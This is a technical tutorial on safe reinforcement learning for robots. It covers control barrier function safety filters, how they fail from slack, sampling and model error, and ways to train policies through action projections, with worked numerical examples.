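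The program now always has a solution. At 1 m and 3 m/s, with the corrected $h$ and $\alpha = 1$, the condition requires braking at 2.83 m/s². With a large enough $\ell$, the filter brakes at essentially 2 m/s² and slack covers the rest. This is the best available action, but it does not prevent the collision. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) include slack for these cases, where a violation has become inevitable, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*.

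Slack also weakens the constraint when the condition is feasible. Suppose the proposal misses the condition by $D$ and the action's own limits play no part. Solving the program gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{D}{1 + 2\ell\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

With $\ell = 10{,}000$ and $\lVert a\rVert = 1$, as for the round robot, slack absorbs one part in 20,000 of the shortfall, which is harmless. If $\lVert a\rVert$ is 0.001 instead, slack absorbs 98% of the shortfall, and the filter barely changes the unsafe proposal.

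An invalid barrier shows up in the training log as slack at states where $h$ is still positive. A designer can also look for such states before training by sampling states with $h$ near zero and computing the largest $\dot h$ the machine can achieve at each one within its limits. A negative value at a state with $h = 0$ proves the barrier is invalid. If no sampled state fails, the barrier may still be invalid at states outside the sample.

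### Commands held for a whole time step

A barrier filter's guarantee can fail between time steps, because the computer checks the barrier condition only when it chooses an action and then holds that action until the next step. Suppose a robot has to stay inside a disc of radius 1 m around the origin, with $h = 1 - \lVert x\rVert$ and $\alpha = 5$ per second. At (0.9, 0), $h$ is 0.1 and the condition is $v_x \le 0.5$. The velocity (0.5, 4) satisfies it, because movement in the $y$ direction is parallel to the edge at that instant. But the robot moves in a straight line while the edge curves, so after 0.1 s the robot is outside the disc at (0.95, 0.4), where $h \approx -0.03$. If the filter can correct the velocity after 0.01 s, the robot is still inside at (0.905, 0.04), where $h \approx 0.094$.

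Reducing the step by a factor of ten reduces the error much more. A straight-line estimate predicts $h = 0.05$ after 0.1 s and 0.095 after 0.01 s, so the estimate is wrong by 0.081 in the first case and by 0.0009 in the second. Yang and colleagues turn this into a general bound for robots that move at exactly the commanded velocity. If $\mu(\Delta t)$ is the largest error of the straight-line estimate over one step, and $\alpha\Delta t$ is above 0 and at most 1, then after $k$ steps

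$$h(x_k) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\, h(x_0) \;-\; \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}.$$

The first term is the decay that the barrier condition permits. The second comes from adding up the errors. Each step contributes at most $\mu$, and every later step multiplies that contribution by $1-\alpha\Delta t$, so the total can't exceed $\mu/(\alpha\Delta t)$. Because $\mu$ shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, this term vanishes as the steps get shorter.

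The bound allows $h$ to become slightly negative. If the errors in the disc example were the largest anywhere, the robot could end up 16 cm outside the disc with 0.1 s steps, or 1.8 cm outside with 0.01 s steps. A designer could therefore restore the guarantee at 0.01 s by making the disc in the filter 2 cm smaller. The theorem also assumes that $h$ is smooth, that the corrected velocity doesn't jump as the position changes, and that the robot stays in some bounded region. The theorem covers only the sampled instants, so a fast robot could pass through a thin post between two samples, with $h$ positive at both. Yang and colleagues conclude that steps of about 0.01 s or less are usually short enough.

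The obstacle is an easier case than the disc because a robot moving in a straight line past a round obstacle ends up further from it than the linear estimate predicts. The error is therefore always on the safe side, and the round robot needs only $\alpha\Delta t \le 1$. With $\alpha = 20$ and steps of 0.1 s, $\alpha\Delta t = 2$, which breaks this condition. The filter would permit full speed at a gap of 6 cm, and the robot would overrun the boundary by 4 cm.

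If shortening the step for the whole system is impractical, Emam and colleagues suggest holding the policy's proposed action fixed while the filter recomputes its correction more often. Another approach is to impose a stricter condition that accounts for everything that can happen before the next sample. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) describes three such methods and proposes less cautious versions, because the originals can make some safe states unreachable or apply stronger control than necessary. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues instead build the filter on an approximate model of the whole step.

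### Actions that barely affect the barrier

The corrected barrier for the robot and the wall has a weakness at low speed. In $\dot h = -v + vb/2$, the braking rate $b$ is multiplied by $v/2$, so at a standstill no acceleration changes $\dot h$. Suppose the robot is standing 5 mm from the wall and the policy proposes accelerating towards it at 2 m/s². The condition becomes $0 \ge -\alpha h$, which is true, so the filter allows the proposal. In continuous time the filter would intervene as soon as the robot moved. With steps of 0.1 s, the robot could travel 1 cm before the filter's next check, so it hits the wall.

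A filter that is inactive for an instant can admit an action that the next step can't undo. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes this failure and tests three remedies in simulation and on a real quadrotor. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) traces the failure to designers' assumption that the action affects $\dot h$ in every state. In the example, the filter would avoid the failure if it also computed $h$ at the predicted next state and rejected the acceleration when that value is negative.

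Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, encountered a more persistent form of the problem with a simulated quadrotor that had to stay above a minimum altitude. Thrust changes the vertical speed first and the altitude only later, so $\lVert a\rVert$ was 0.0000547 when the barrier used altitude alone. Adding a multiple of the vertical speed to the barrier raised $\lVert a\rVert$ to 0.00221, which they describe as enough for meaningful corrections. But with their slack weight of 10,000, slack would still absorb about 91% of any shortfall by the formula above. The designer has to choose the slack weight relative to $\lVert a\rVert^2$, or rescale the constraint so that $\lVert a\rVert$ is close to 1.

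### An inaccurate model

If the model of the machine is wrong, the filter enforces the condition on a prediction and the real $h$ may fall faster. A robust barrier function guards against every error in a chosen set $D$. Emam and colleagues add an unknown disturbance $d$ to the equations of motion and require

$$\nabla h\cdot\big(f + g\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha h \;-\; \min_{d\in D}\,\nabla h\cdot d.$$

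The last term is the worst-case effect of the disturbance on $h$. Like Cheng and colleagues, they estimate the disturbance with Gaussian processes and allow for two standard deviations. Using one process for each component of the state makes $D$ a box, so the worst case is easy to compute. Suppose the round robot's predicted drift is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s in each direction. Directly in front of the obstacle, the tightened condition lowers the permitted closing speed from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s. At (0.8, 1.6), where errors in both directions matter, the permitted speed drops to 0.36 m/s.

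Unlike in the filter of Cheng and colleagues, the correction remains a quadratic program even for curved barriers.

The guarantee holds only while the model's errors stay inside the box the filter assumes. If the Gaussian process is well calibrated, a box of two standard deviations either way covers about 95.5% of errors in each component, so about 45 errors per component would fall outside it in an episode of 1,000 steps. One such error rarely causes a violation when $h$ is large, but it may near the boundary.

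### A learned filter on four machines

Kushwaha and Biron learned the whole model from data. Their method adds 32 nonlinear features to the state and fits a linear model that predicts how the longer list changes with the action, an approach based on Koopman operator theory. They fitted each model to 10,000 random transitions. On 2,000 further transitions they measured how far the predicted $h$ was from the real one, and took the 95th percentile of this error as a margin $\rho$. The filter then requires

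$$h(\text{predicted next state}) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(\text{current state}) + \rho,$$

with $\eta = 0.9$. A cart balancing a pole had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre of its track, the quadrotor had to stay above its minimum altitude, and two simulated walking robots had a speed limit. The table compares the filtered agent with plain SAC, averaged over three training runs. Each pair of numbers gives the filtered agent first.

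| Task | Margin $\rho$ | Lowest $h$ with the filter | Share of steps in violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0009 | 1.94 | 0% / 23.0% | 9.6 / 9.6 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 1.81 | 0% / 35.0% | 23.9 / 28.4 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | about 0.24 to 0.36 | 0.4% / 12.5% | 32.3 / 31.4 |
| Walker | 0.698 | −7.81 | 37.0% / 77.8% | 66 / 778 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | −18.82 | 82.8% / 97.9% | 191 / 979 |

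Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the filter works when $\rho$ is small, as on CartPole and the quadrotor, and is effectively inactive when $\rho$ is large, as on Walker and HalfCheetah. The walking robots' speed changes abruptly when their feet hit the ground, and the linear model can't predict these changes. Adding more features of the same kind didn't help. On Walker, a Lagrangian version of SAC had violations on only 3.3% of steps and earned a slightly higher return than the filtered agent.

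The paper gives two explanations for the inactive filters. The first, which is convincing, is that when $h$ is positive but small, a large $\rho$ requires the robot to slow down more in one step than its motors allow, so the filter relies on slack. The second is that once $h$ is very negative, the right-hand side of the condition becomes negative and every action satisfies it. The formula does not support this. At Walker's lowest $h$ of −7.81, the condition still requires a predicted $h$ of at least −0.08 one step later, which is an almost complete recovery. Slack is the more likely cause here too.

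An experiment with $\eta$ on Walker shows that a single metric can be misleading. With $\eta = 0.7$, the filter changed 85% of actions and violations fell to 6.7%, but the average return fell from 2,607 to about 26 because the robot hardly learned to walk. With the stricter $\eta = 0.5$, slack was active at most steps, the filter changed only 6.2% of actions, and the violation rate was 84.5%. These two settings had one training run each. After 150,000 steps, every setting had looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to move fast.

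The table is weak evidence of how many violations the filter prevented, because the filtered agents' violation rates seem to refer to a different limit from the others'. On the two walking tasks, the average cost of every unfiltered method is 1,000 times its violation rate, as it would be if each unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode cost 1, but the filtered agents' figures don't match in this way. On CartPole balancing, the filtered and unfiltered agents have the same average cost, yet one has no violations and the other has 23%. The lowest $h$ on CartPole is also impossible if $h$ is in metres, since no barrier on a track 0.4 m long can exceed 0.4 while the cart is within its limits.

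A small $\rho$ does not guarantee a safe episode either. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that covering two barriers for 1,000 steps with 98% probability would require an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000 for each barrier at each step. They used 2,000 calibration transitions, which are too few to establish that rate, and estimate that about 100,000 or more would be needed. The transitions also came from random actions, while a trained policy visits different states. Kushwaha and Biron recommend comparing the real errors with $\rho$ throughout training.

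### Finding a valid barrier

Stopping distance provided a valid barrier in the example of the robot and the wall because the problem has one direction of motion and one obvious emergency action. For most machines, finding such a function is the hardest part of the method. It is easy to check that one boundary state has an action that stops $h$ from falling, but there are infinitely many boundary states, and changing $h$ to fix one can break another. A designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing a very small set, such as the states in which a robot is almost at rest, but then the robot can hardly do anything. Training a classifier to separate safe states from unsafe ones doesn't solve the problem because, as Kushwaha and Biron note, high accuracy does not show that the robot can stay among the safe states.

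In Yun and colleagues' method, the backup policy replaces the emergency manoeuvre. The barrier's value is the lower of two quantities, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and the margin inside the small proven region at the end. The feasible set is never empty within the protected set, because the backup action always satisfies the constraints.

A better backup policy protects a larger set of states and so restricts the robot less. Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the small region, discounted by the number of steps it takes, and nothing if the path becomes unsafe first. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling. The trained backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Close to the ceiling,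 the figures were 69% and 36%. The quadrotor also followed the loop more closely with the trained backup policy, with an average position error of 0.59 m compared with 1.34 m for the hand-designed one. Both policies kept the quadrotor below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes.

A conventional two-stage barrier was just as safe, but its position error was 3.71 m. Thrust appears in the second derivative of altitude, while rotation appears only in higher derivatives, so this filter could correct the thrust but not the rotation.

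The simulated path adds constraints at many points in time. With three walls instead of one, the quadratic program grew from 110 inequalities to 312, and the time per decision rose from 0.62 ms to 0.82 ms, which is fast enough for most robots. The method solves the problem of limited actuators and makes barriers much easier to find. A more serious restriction than computing time is that the guarantee requires exactly known dynamics, so model error remains an open problem. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware.

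### Safe robots that get stuck

The round robot that stopped in front of the obstacle in the previous section had reached a resting point created by the filter. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a controller would reach its goal from anywhere without a filter, adding the filter can create new resting points only on the boundary of the safe set. For the round robot, these are the points where it touches the obstacle and the proposed velocity points straight at the obstacle's centre, so the filter removes the whole velocity. Their positions don't depend on $\alpha$, so tuning $\alpha$ can't remove them.

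Whether the robot gets trapped depends on the policy. Suppose the goal is at (4, 0) and the policy proposes a velocity of 0.2 times the remaining distance in each direction. The only new resting point is again (1, 0), and it is unstable. If the policy instead corrects sideways errors with a factor of 1, this point becomes stable and the robot stays there, because at a small sideways offset $y$ the obstacle's curvature pushes the robot outwards at a rate of $0.6y$ while the policy pulls it back at a rate of $y$. Two more resting points appear at $(1.5, \pm 0.87)$, both unstable.

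This agrees with a counting rule by Mestres and colleagues for systems with two state variables. Under their conditions, a bounded obstacle creates an odd number of resting points, $2l-1$, of which $l$ are saddle points (unstable in one direction and stable in another). In a bounded safe set, such as the disc, the number is even and half are saddle points. They also find filter settings that rule out endless loops in two dimensions and, under mild assumptions, settings that keep the paths bounded.

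Chen and colleagues propose tuning the controller and the filter together. They simulate the filtered robot from many starting points and adjust $\alpha$ along with the controller's gains and the weights the filter uses to measure the size of a correction, so that the robot ends up closer to its goal. A constraint on the adjustments ensures that the controller would still reach the goal without the filter. In a disc, the tuning removed both original resting points. With one round obstacle, a stable resting point disappeared and apparently only an unstable one remained. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, three stable resting points became unstable, and the robot reached the goal from every tested starting point.

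All three examples use the simplest machine, a point that moves at the commanded velocity. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers and provides no comparable result for neural-network policies.

### What to log

A violation count alone can't show whether the filter is working, the filter has stopped acting, or the robot isn't moving. The following measurements are easy to record at every step, and their worst values matter more than their averages.

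| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause and first repair |
|---|---|---|
| Solver status and slack | Slack above rounding error while $h \ge 0$ | The barrier ignores an actuator limit, or $\rho$ is too large. Include the stopping distance or improve the model. |
| Real limit violations, from a sensor or the simulator | A violation while $h > 0$ | $h$ describes the wrong set or uses the wrong units. |
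| $h$ at each step and, in simulation, between steps | $h$ falls below $(1-\alpha\Delta t)$ times its last value | The step is too long or the model is wrong. Run the filter faster or add a margin. |
| Predicted and measured $h$ at the next step | Errors exceed $\rho$ more often than in calibration | The policy has reached states that the model does not cover. Collect new data and refit. |
| $\lVert a\rVert$, the effect of the action on $\dot h$ | Close to zero when $h$ is small | The filter can't act. Change the barrier, or check the next state directly. |
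| Proposed and executed actions | Large proposals, almost no movement | The robot is at a resting point created by the filter. Retune the policy and the filter together. |
| Share of corrected actions, next to the return | Nearly every action corrected and a very low return | The constraint is too tight for the policy to learn the task. |

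## Projecting infeasible actions and training the policy through the projection

Projection keeps the robot within its limits but makes training harder, because many different proposed actions lead to the same movement and reward. Depending on how the algorithm accounts for the projection, the policy may learn slowly, learn from meaningless gradients, or stop learning in some states.

### The nearest feasible action and its Jacobian

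Euclidean projection turns a proposed action $u$ into

$$P_s(u) = \arg\min_{a \in A(s)} \tfrac12 \lVert a - u \rVert^2 .$$

If the feasible set is a box, the projection clips each component to its own bounds. At the round robot's starting point, the barrier condition and the velocity limits together give the box $[-1, 0.5] \times [-1, 1]$, so the proposal (1.0, 0.2) becomes the executed action (0.5, 0.2).

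To train the policy through this step, an algorithm needs to know how the executed action changes when the proposal shifts a little. The matrix of these rates is the Jacobian of the projection. For linear constraints it follows from the conditions that any solution of the quadratic program meets. Let $G$ contain the constraint rows that hold with equality at the executed action, and $g$ their limits. Then

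$$P_s(u) = u - G^\top\lambda, \qquad G\,P_s(u) = g,$$

where the multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$ measure how hard each constraint pushes back. As long as a small shift in $u$ leaves the same constraints active, the executed action can only move in directions that $G$ maps to zero. Solving for that movement gives

$$\frac{\partial P_s}{\partial u} = I - G^\top (G G^\top)^{-1} G,$$

if the rows of $G$ are independent. This matrix keeps movement along the boundary and deletes movement at right angles to it. In the example, the only active row is $G = (1, 0)$, and the Jacobian is

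$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the proposed forward speed from 1.0 to 1.1 m/s changes nothing, while a change in the sideways speed passes through in full.

Differentiable optimisation layers automate this calculation, so a projection can serve as the last layer of a neural network. OptNet, from 2017, handles quadratic programs, and cvxpylayers, from 2019, handles a wider class of convex problems. According to Kasaura and colleagues, two reinforcement learning methods build on these tools: OptLayer, which trained the industrial arm described earlier, uses OptNet, and PROF uses the differentiable convex layers. The layer solves the optimisation problem in the forward pass and differentiates the optimality conditions at the solution in the backward pass, using the same reasoning as above with more general constraints. This takes a lot of computation, and Bhatia and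 colleagues note that the OptNet paper reports success only on small problems.

With the projection in place, the actor's update from DDPG gains one factor:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_a Q(s_i,a)\big|_{a=P_{s_i}(\mu_\theta(s_i))}\;\; \frac{\partial P_{s_i}}{\partial u}\bigg|_{u=\mu_\theta(s_i)}\; \nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s_i).$$

### The zero-gradient problem

Suppose the critic has learned that the best velocity at the starting point is (0.2, 0.4), slower and further to the side than the robot now moves:

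$$Q = -(v_x - 0.2)^2 - (v_y - 0.4)^2.$$

At the executed action (0.5, 0.2), its gradient is (−0.6, 0.4), which points toward less forward speed and more sideways speed. Multiplying by the Jacobian turns this into (0, 0.4). The policy learns to steer, but in this state it never learns to slow down, even though a slower speed is feasible and better.

The table shows what happens to the critic's gradient in three other cases. The wall is the one from the earlier example, which limits $v_y$ to 0.15.

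| Case | Proposed | Executed | Critic's gradient | Gradient after the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| Obstacle ahead, later in training | (1.0, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Obstacle ahead, wall to the side | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.15) | (−0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Feasible proposal | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (−0.4, 0.4) |

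The whole gradient vanishes in two situations. With the wall, the executed action is at a corner, where there are as many independent active constraints as action components, so it has no direction left to move in. In the second row, the action can still move along the boundary, but the critic's gradient is perpendicular to it. The policy then stays at (1.0, 0.4) with $Q = -0.09$, although (0.2, 0.4) would give 0.

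An action with a single component has no direction along the boundary, so the gradient through the projection is zero for every infeasible proposal. Lin and colleagues, who named the zero-gradient problem in this setting, give the example of a network whose single output must not be negative. Projection replaces every negative output with zero, which is the ReLU function, and its gradient is zero for all negative inputs.

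A curved boundary also weakens the gradient that remains along it. If two torques must lie in the disc $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 0.05$, whose radius is 0.224, the projection passes on only 22% of the gradient along the edge for a proposal at distance 1 from the centre, and 11% at distance 2. The policy therefore learns slowest when its proposals are far outside the set.

The policy can still recover in a state with no gradient because the network shares its weights across states, so updates from states where the robot is further from the obstacle also change the action it outputs here. But if the problem affects much of the state space, most samples contribute little or nothing to training.

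### The safeguard as part of the policy or of the environment

An algorithm doesn't have to differentiate through the projection. It can treat the correction as part of the environment, like friction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs.

If the safeguard is treated as part of the policy, the critic learns the value of executed actions, and the actor's update includes the safeguard's Jacobian. Computing the critic's training target then also requires projecting the next action before evaluating it.

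If the safeguard is treated as part of the environment, the replay buffer stores the actions the policy proposes. The critic learns the value of proposing (1.0, 0.2), whatever the robot actually does, and the actor uses its ordinary update, without the projection's Jacobian. The learning algorithm is unchanged and keeps any theoretical guarantees it had. The training loop solves the projection only when the robot acts.

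The projection can be treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment, and the best achievable return is the same either way. In both designs, the proposed action is projected before it produces a reward and a next state. Any feasible policy in one design has a counterpart in the other, because a policy can propose feasible actions and the projection leaves them unchanged.

The environment design doesn't escape the loss of information. With an exact critic, the value of a proposal in the example is

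$$Q_{\text{env}} = -\big(\min(v_x, 0.5) - 0.2\big)^2 - (v_y - 0.4)^2$$

for every proposal inside the robot's original velocity limits. This function is flat in $v_x$ above 0.5, and its gradient at (1.0, 0.2) is again (0, 0.4). Markgraf and colleagues call the cause action aliasing: all proposals that lie outwards from a boundary point, at right angles to the boundary, have the same consequences. At a corner, a whole wedge of proposals does.

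In practice the critic is an approximation. A neural network fitted to samples tends to smooth out the kink at 0.5 and leave some slope beyond it, whereas the Jacobian is exactly zero there at every update. In the example, that slope would probably point towards lower speeds, since lower speeds did better in the critic's training samples. This gives the environment design a chance to learn where the policy design has none, but the advantage comes from approximation error and could disappear as the critic improves.

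Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a quadrotor in one fixed state. They train a critic and then update a single action 50 times. Without a safeguard, the action reaches the optimum, which is safe. With the safeguard in the environment, the action stays outside the safe set, and its projection is not the best safe action. With the safeguard in the policy, the action makes no progress perpendicular to the boundary. In a second illustration, a navigation task, the policy design gets stuck on a corner of the safe set.

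### Random policies

For some algorithms, the two designs are equivalent. One is A2C (advantage actor-critic), which updates a random policy much as PPO does, but without the cap on each update. Its critic estimates only the value of states, so it takes no action as input. Markgraf and colleagues prove that with the usual estimate of how much better an action did than expected, both designs produce the same update at every iteration.

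Projection concentrates probability on the boundary. If forward speed is capped at 0.5 and the proposed speed has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, then 84% of proposals end at exactly 0.5, and an ordinary probability density can't describe that spike. The proof relies on a 2020 result that the algorithm can use the probability of the proposed action instead of the projected one and still get an unbiased gradient.

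Randomness also reduces the zero-gradient problem. In the same example, 16% of proposals fall below 0.5, and most of these earn more reward than those at the boundary, so the policy learns to slow down. If the mean were 2.0 instead, only about one proposal in 740 would fall below 0.5, and the policy would learn very little from each batch. The paper's theory omits the further terms that PPO and SAC add to their updates.

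### Mixing the two designs

Several early methods train the critic on executed actions, as in the policy design, but update the actor using the critic's gradient at the raw proposed action, without the projection's Jacobian. This is easy to program by accident, since it only requires projecting actions before they reach the motors and storing the executed actions in the replay buffer.

In the example, the buffer then contains no forward speed above 0.5. The actor's update uses the critic's gradient at (1.0, 0.2), where the critic has no training data. If the critic happens to extrapolate the quadratic correctly, the gradient is (−1.6, 0.4), and the policy slows down faster than with either sound design. If the critic's output instead keeps rising with speed beyond 0.5, the policy learns to propose ever higher speeds.

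Ordinary training would correct such an error, because an agent that overestimates an action tries it and gets a lower return than predicted. Here the robot never executes the overestimated action. It executes (0.5, 0.2) again, which gives the critic no information about (1.0, 0.2), so the error can persist indefinitely. The update also has a mathematical problem, which Kasaura and colleagues explain. The goal is to improve the return of the policy combined with the projection, but the update follows the gradient of a different quantity.

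Bhatia and colleagues used this combination in one of their methods for allocating ambulances and bicycles, and added a penalty for constraint violations to the actor's update. They acknowledge that the value of infeasible actions is "theoretically undefined" when the critic trains only on feasible ones. They also had to tune the penalty weight separately for each task, using 1,000 for ambulances and 100,000 for bicycles. In the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, training the critic on proposals instead gave clearly better results on most of the walking tasks.

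### Penalising the distance to the feasible set

The most common repair is a penalty for each correction. In the environment design, the algorithm subtracts it from the reward, usually in the form

$$w\,\lVert u - P_s(u) \rVert^2 .$$

For the proposal (1.0, 0.2) and $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.25, and its gradient pushes $v_x$ down at a rate of 1.0. The penalty has to depend on the distance, because a fixed penalty for every correction would be the same at $v_x = 0.6$ as at $v_x = 1.0$ and would leave the critic as flat as before. Markgraf and colleagues cite simulations from 2023 and quadrotor hardware experiments from 2025 in which proportional penalties worked better than fixed ones or none.

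A penalty for proposing infeasible actions doesn't require trading safety against reward, unlike a penalty for entering a forbidden zone, because any policy can avoid it by proposing the action that the robot would have executed anyway. The best achievable return is therefore the same for every penalty weight $w$. A large $w$ can still impair training, because exploration noise near the boundary incurs penalties, and an imprecise critic then undervalues nearby feasible actions.

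A reward penalty is less useful in the policy design. The critic there receives only executed actions, so it would attribute the penalty for proposing (1.0, 0.2) to the executed action (0.5, 0.2), and the projection's Jacobian would still remove the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary. Methods of this type instead add the distance to the actor's loss, where its gradient acts directly on the proposed action. In the example, the combined gradient at (1.0, 0.2) is (−1.0, 0.4).

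The gradient of the squared distance shrinks as the proposal approaches the boundary. At $v_x = 0.51$ it is only 0.02. With small, exact steps the proposal moves ever closer to 0.5 without crossing it, and while it stays outside, it is unaffected by any higher value the critic assigns to lower speeds. Consistent with this, Markgraf and colleagues find that this loss brings proposals to the boundary but not into the interior. The gradient of the unsquared distance doesn't shrink, so it tends to carry the proposal across. Kasaura and colleagues use penalties of that kind.

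The distance loss also considers only the current step. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic for the policy design, which takes proposals as input and estimates the discounted sum of future distance penalties. The actor's update subtracts this critic's gradient. A feasible action that leads to many later corrections is then penalized more than one that doesn't, so the policy also gets a signal inside the feasible set. In their illustrations, this penalty critic moves the action into the interior. This may again be partly because a neural network smooths the edge, since with exact critics the immediate penalty would have the same fading gradient as the distance loss.

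The tanh output can weaken all of these repairs. Kasaura and colleagues use a tanh to bound the network's output before projecting it, because their solver could fail on very distant points. When the tanh output is 0.99, its slope is only about 0.02, so any gradient that would move the action back towards the feasible set is multiplied by 0.02 before it reaches the weights.

### Experiments on the two designs

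Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3, which has a deterministic policy, and A2C, which has a stochastic one, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a point around three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2. The table gives TD3's average returns, using the best penalty weight for each repaired version. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

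| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, the environment design did much better on three of the four tasks. Several runs of the policy design never converged, as would be expected from the zero gradients. Both repairs improved the policy design on every task. With the chosen repair, it matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task in the paper's statistical tests.

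That comparison slightly favors the repaired versions, because the paper picks the best of four weights using the same test returns it reports. For the policy design, it also picks the better of two repairs, while the unrepaired versions get one attempt. Averages also vary a lot between runs, and on the quadrotor the difference between −42.8 and −44.3 is small compared with standard deviations of more than 10.

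Which repair works better seems to depend on whether the best actions lie inside the feasible set or on its boundary. In the balancing and building tasks, safety and performance mostly agree, and the best actions are often inside the set. The penalty critic did best there among the versions of the policy design. In the navigation task, an obstacle always blocks the direct path, so the best feasible action is usually on the boundary, and the simpler distance loss did better.

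The reward penalty had mixed results. On the quadrotor, the unpenalised policy in the environment design needed about 194 corrections per episode. A penalty weight of $w = 2$ cut this to 46 and raised the return. On the pendulum, where the policy needed almost no corrections even without the penalty, the same weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building, $w = 1$ removed all corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. Fewer corrections are therefore poor evidence that the policy has improved.

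With A2C, the two designs gave identical returns on all four tasks, which confirms that they are equivalent. On the pendulum, both versions failed, with a return of −177.1 and about 170 safeguard corrections per episode. A reward penalty raised the return to −24.6, and the distance loss, applied to the policy's mean, raised it to −7.1. In the navigation task, A2C did best without any repair. A penalty of $w = 2$ lowered the return from −19.5 to −56.1 and, strangely, increased corrections from 57 to 100 per episode. The A2C figures for the building need checking because the distance-loss entries are identical to TD3's, including the standard deviations.

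Markgraf and colleagues recommend the unmodified environment design as a strong baseline, especially when a penalty weight is hard to set. They recommend a repaired policy design when the gain justifies three to twelve times the computation.

### Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization

Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian in a different way. Their algorithm, Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization (NFWPO), first computes a better feasible action for each state and then trains the network to output it, as in ordinary regression. It computes this action with the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 optimisation technique that finds the feasible point furthest in the uphill direction and moves part of the way towards it. If the feasible set is convex, this step stays inside it, whereas projected gradient ascent takes a step uphill and then returns to the set.

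For each state in a training batch, NFWPO takes the following steps, shown here with the numbers from the robot example.

1. Project the proposal. The action (1.0, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.2).
2. Compute the critic's gradient at the projected action, which is (−0.6, 0.4). The critic trains on executed actions, so this is a point where its estimate means something.
3. Find the feasible action $c$ with the largest inner product with this gradient. In the box, the answer is the corner (−1, 1).
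4. Move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the projected action to that corner. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the target is

$$(0.5, 0.2) + 0.05\,\big((-1, 1) - (0.5, 0.2)\big) = (0.425,\; 0.24).$$

5. Take one gradient step on the squared distance between the network's proposal and the target, treating the target as fixed.

Training toward the target teaches the policy to slow down as well as to steer, whereas the gradient through the projection could not teach it to slow down. The proposal (1.0, 0.2) is 0.575 above the target in $v_x$ and 0.04 below it in $v_y$, so the loss pushes the proposal in the direction (−1.15, 0.08).

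Most of that push, (−1.0, 0), comes from the squared distance to the projected action and equals the distance loss with $w = 1$. NFWPO adds (−0.15, 0.08), a step towards higher $Q$ that does not pass through the Jacobian. This step still acts when the proposal reaches the boundary, so the policy can move into the interior.

With a fixed rate, a very small gradient, or one that is mostly noise, produces as large a step as a big one, because only the gradient's direction determines the corner. Near the best velocity (0.2, 0.4), the target's forward speed can still jump by 0.06 m/s towards the corner at −1. A small learning rate for the network averages over these jumps. Lin and colleagues set the fixed rate $\alpha$ to 0.05 on most tasks and 0.01 on a simulated running robot.

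They also state that NFWPO reduces to DDPG when there are no constraints. Their proof shows that DDPG's update is equivalent to regression towards the target $\mu(s) + \eta\nabla_a Q$. But NFWPO's step 3 has no solution on an unbounded set, and on a box it selects a corner instead of following the gradient, so the two methods are not strictly equivalent.

### Convergence in the tabular case

The convergence result concerns a simpler version with finitely many states, in which the policy is a table with one action per state and $Q$ is known exactly. Every action in the table stays feasible, so this version needs no projection. Its central quantity is the Frank-Wolfe gap,

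$$g_k(s) = \max_{c \in A(s)}\; \big(c - a_k(s)\big)^\top \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = a_k(s)},$$

where $a_k(s)$ is the action in the table after $k$ iterations. The gap is zero exactly when no feasible direction offers a first-order improvement. At (0.5, 0.2) in the example it is 1.22.

The step size is proportional to the gap:

$$\alpha_k(s) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\min}}{L\,D_s^2}\; g_k(s).$$

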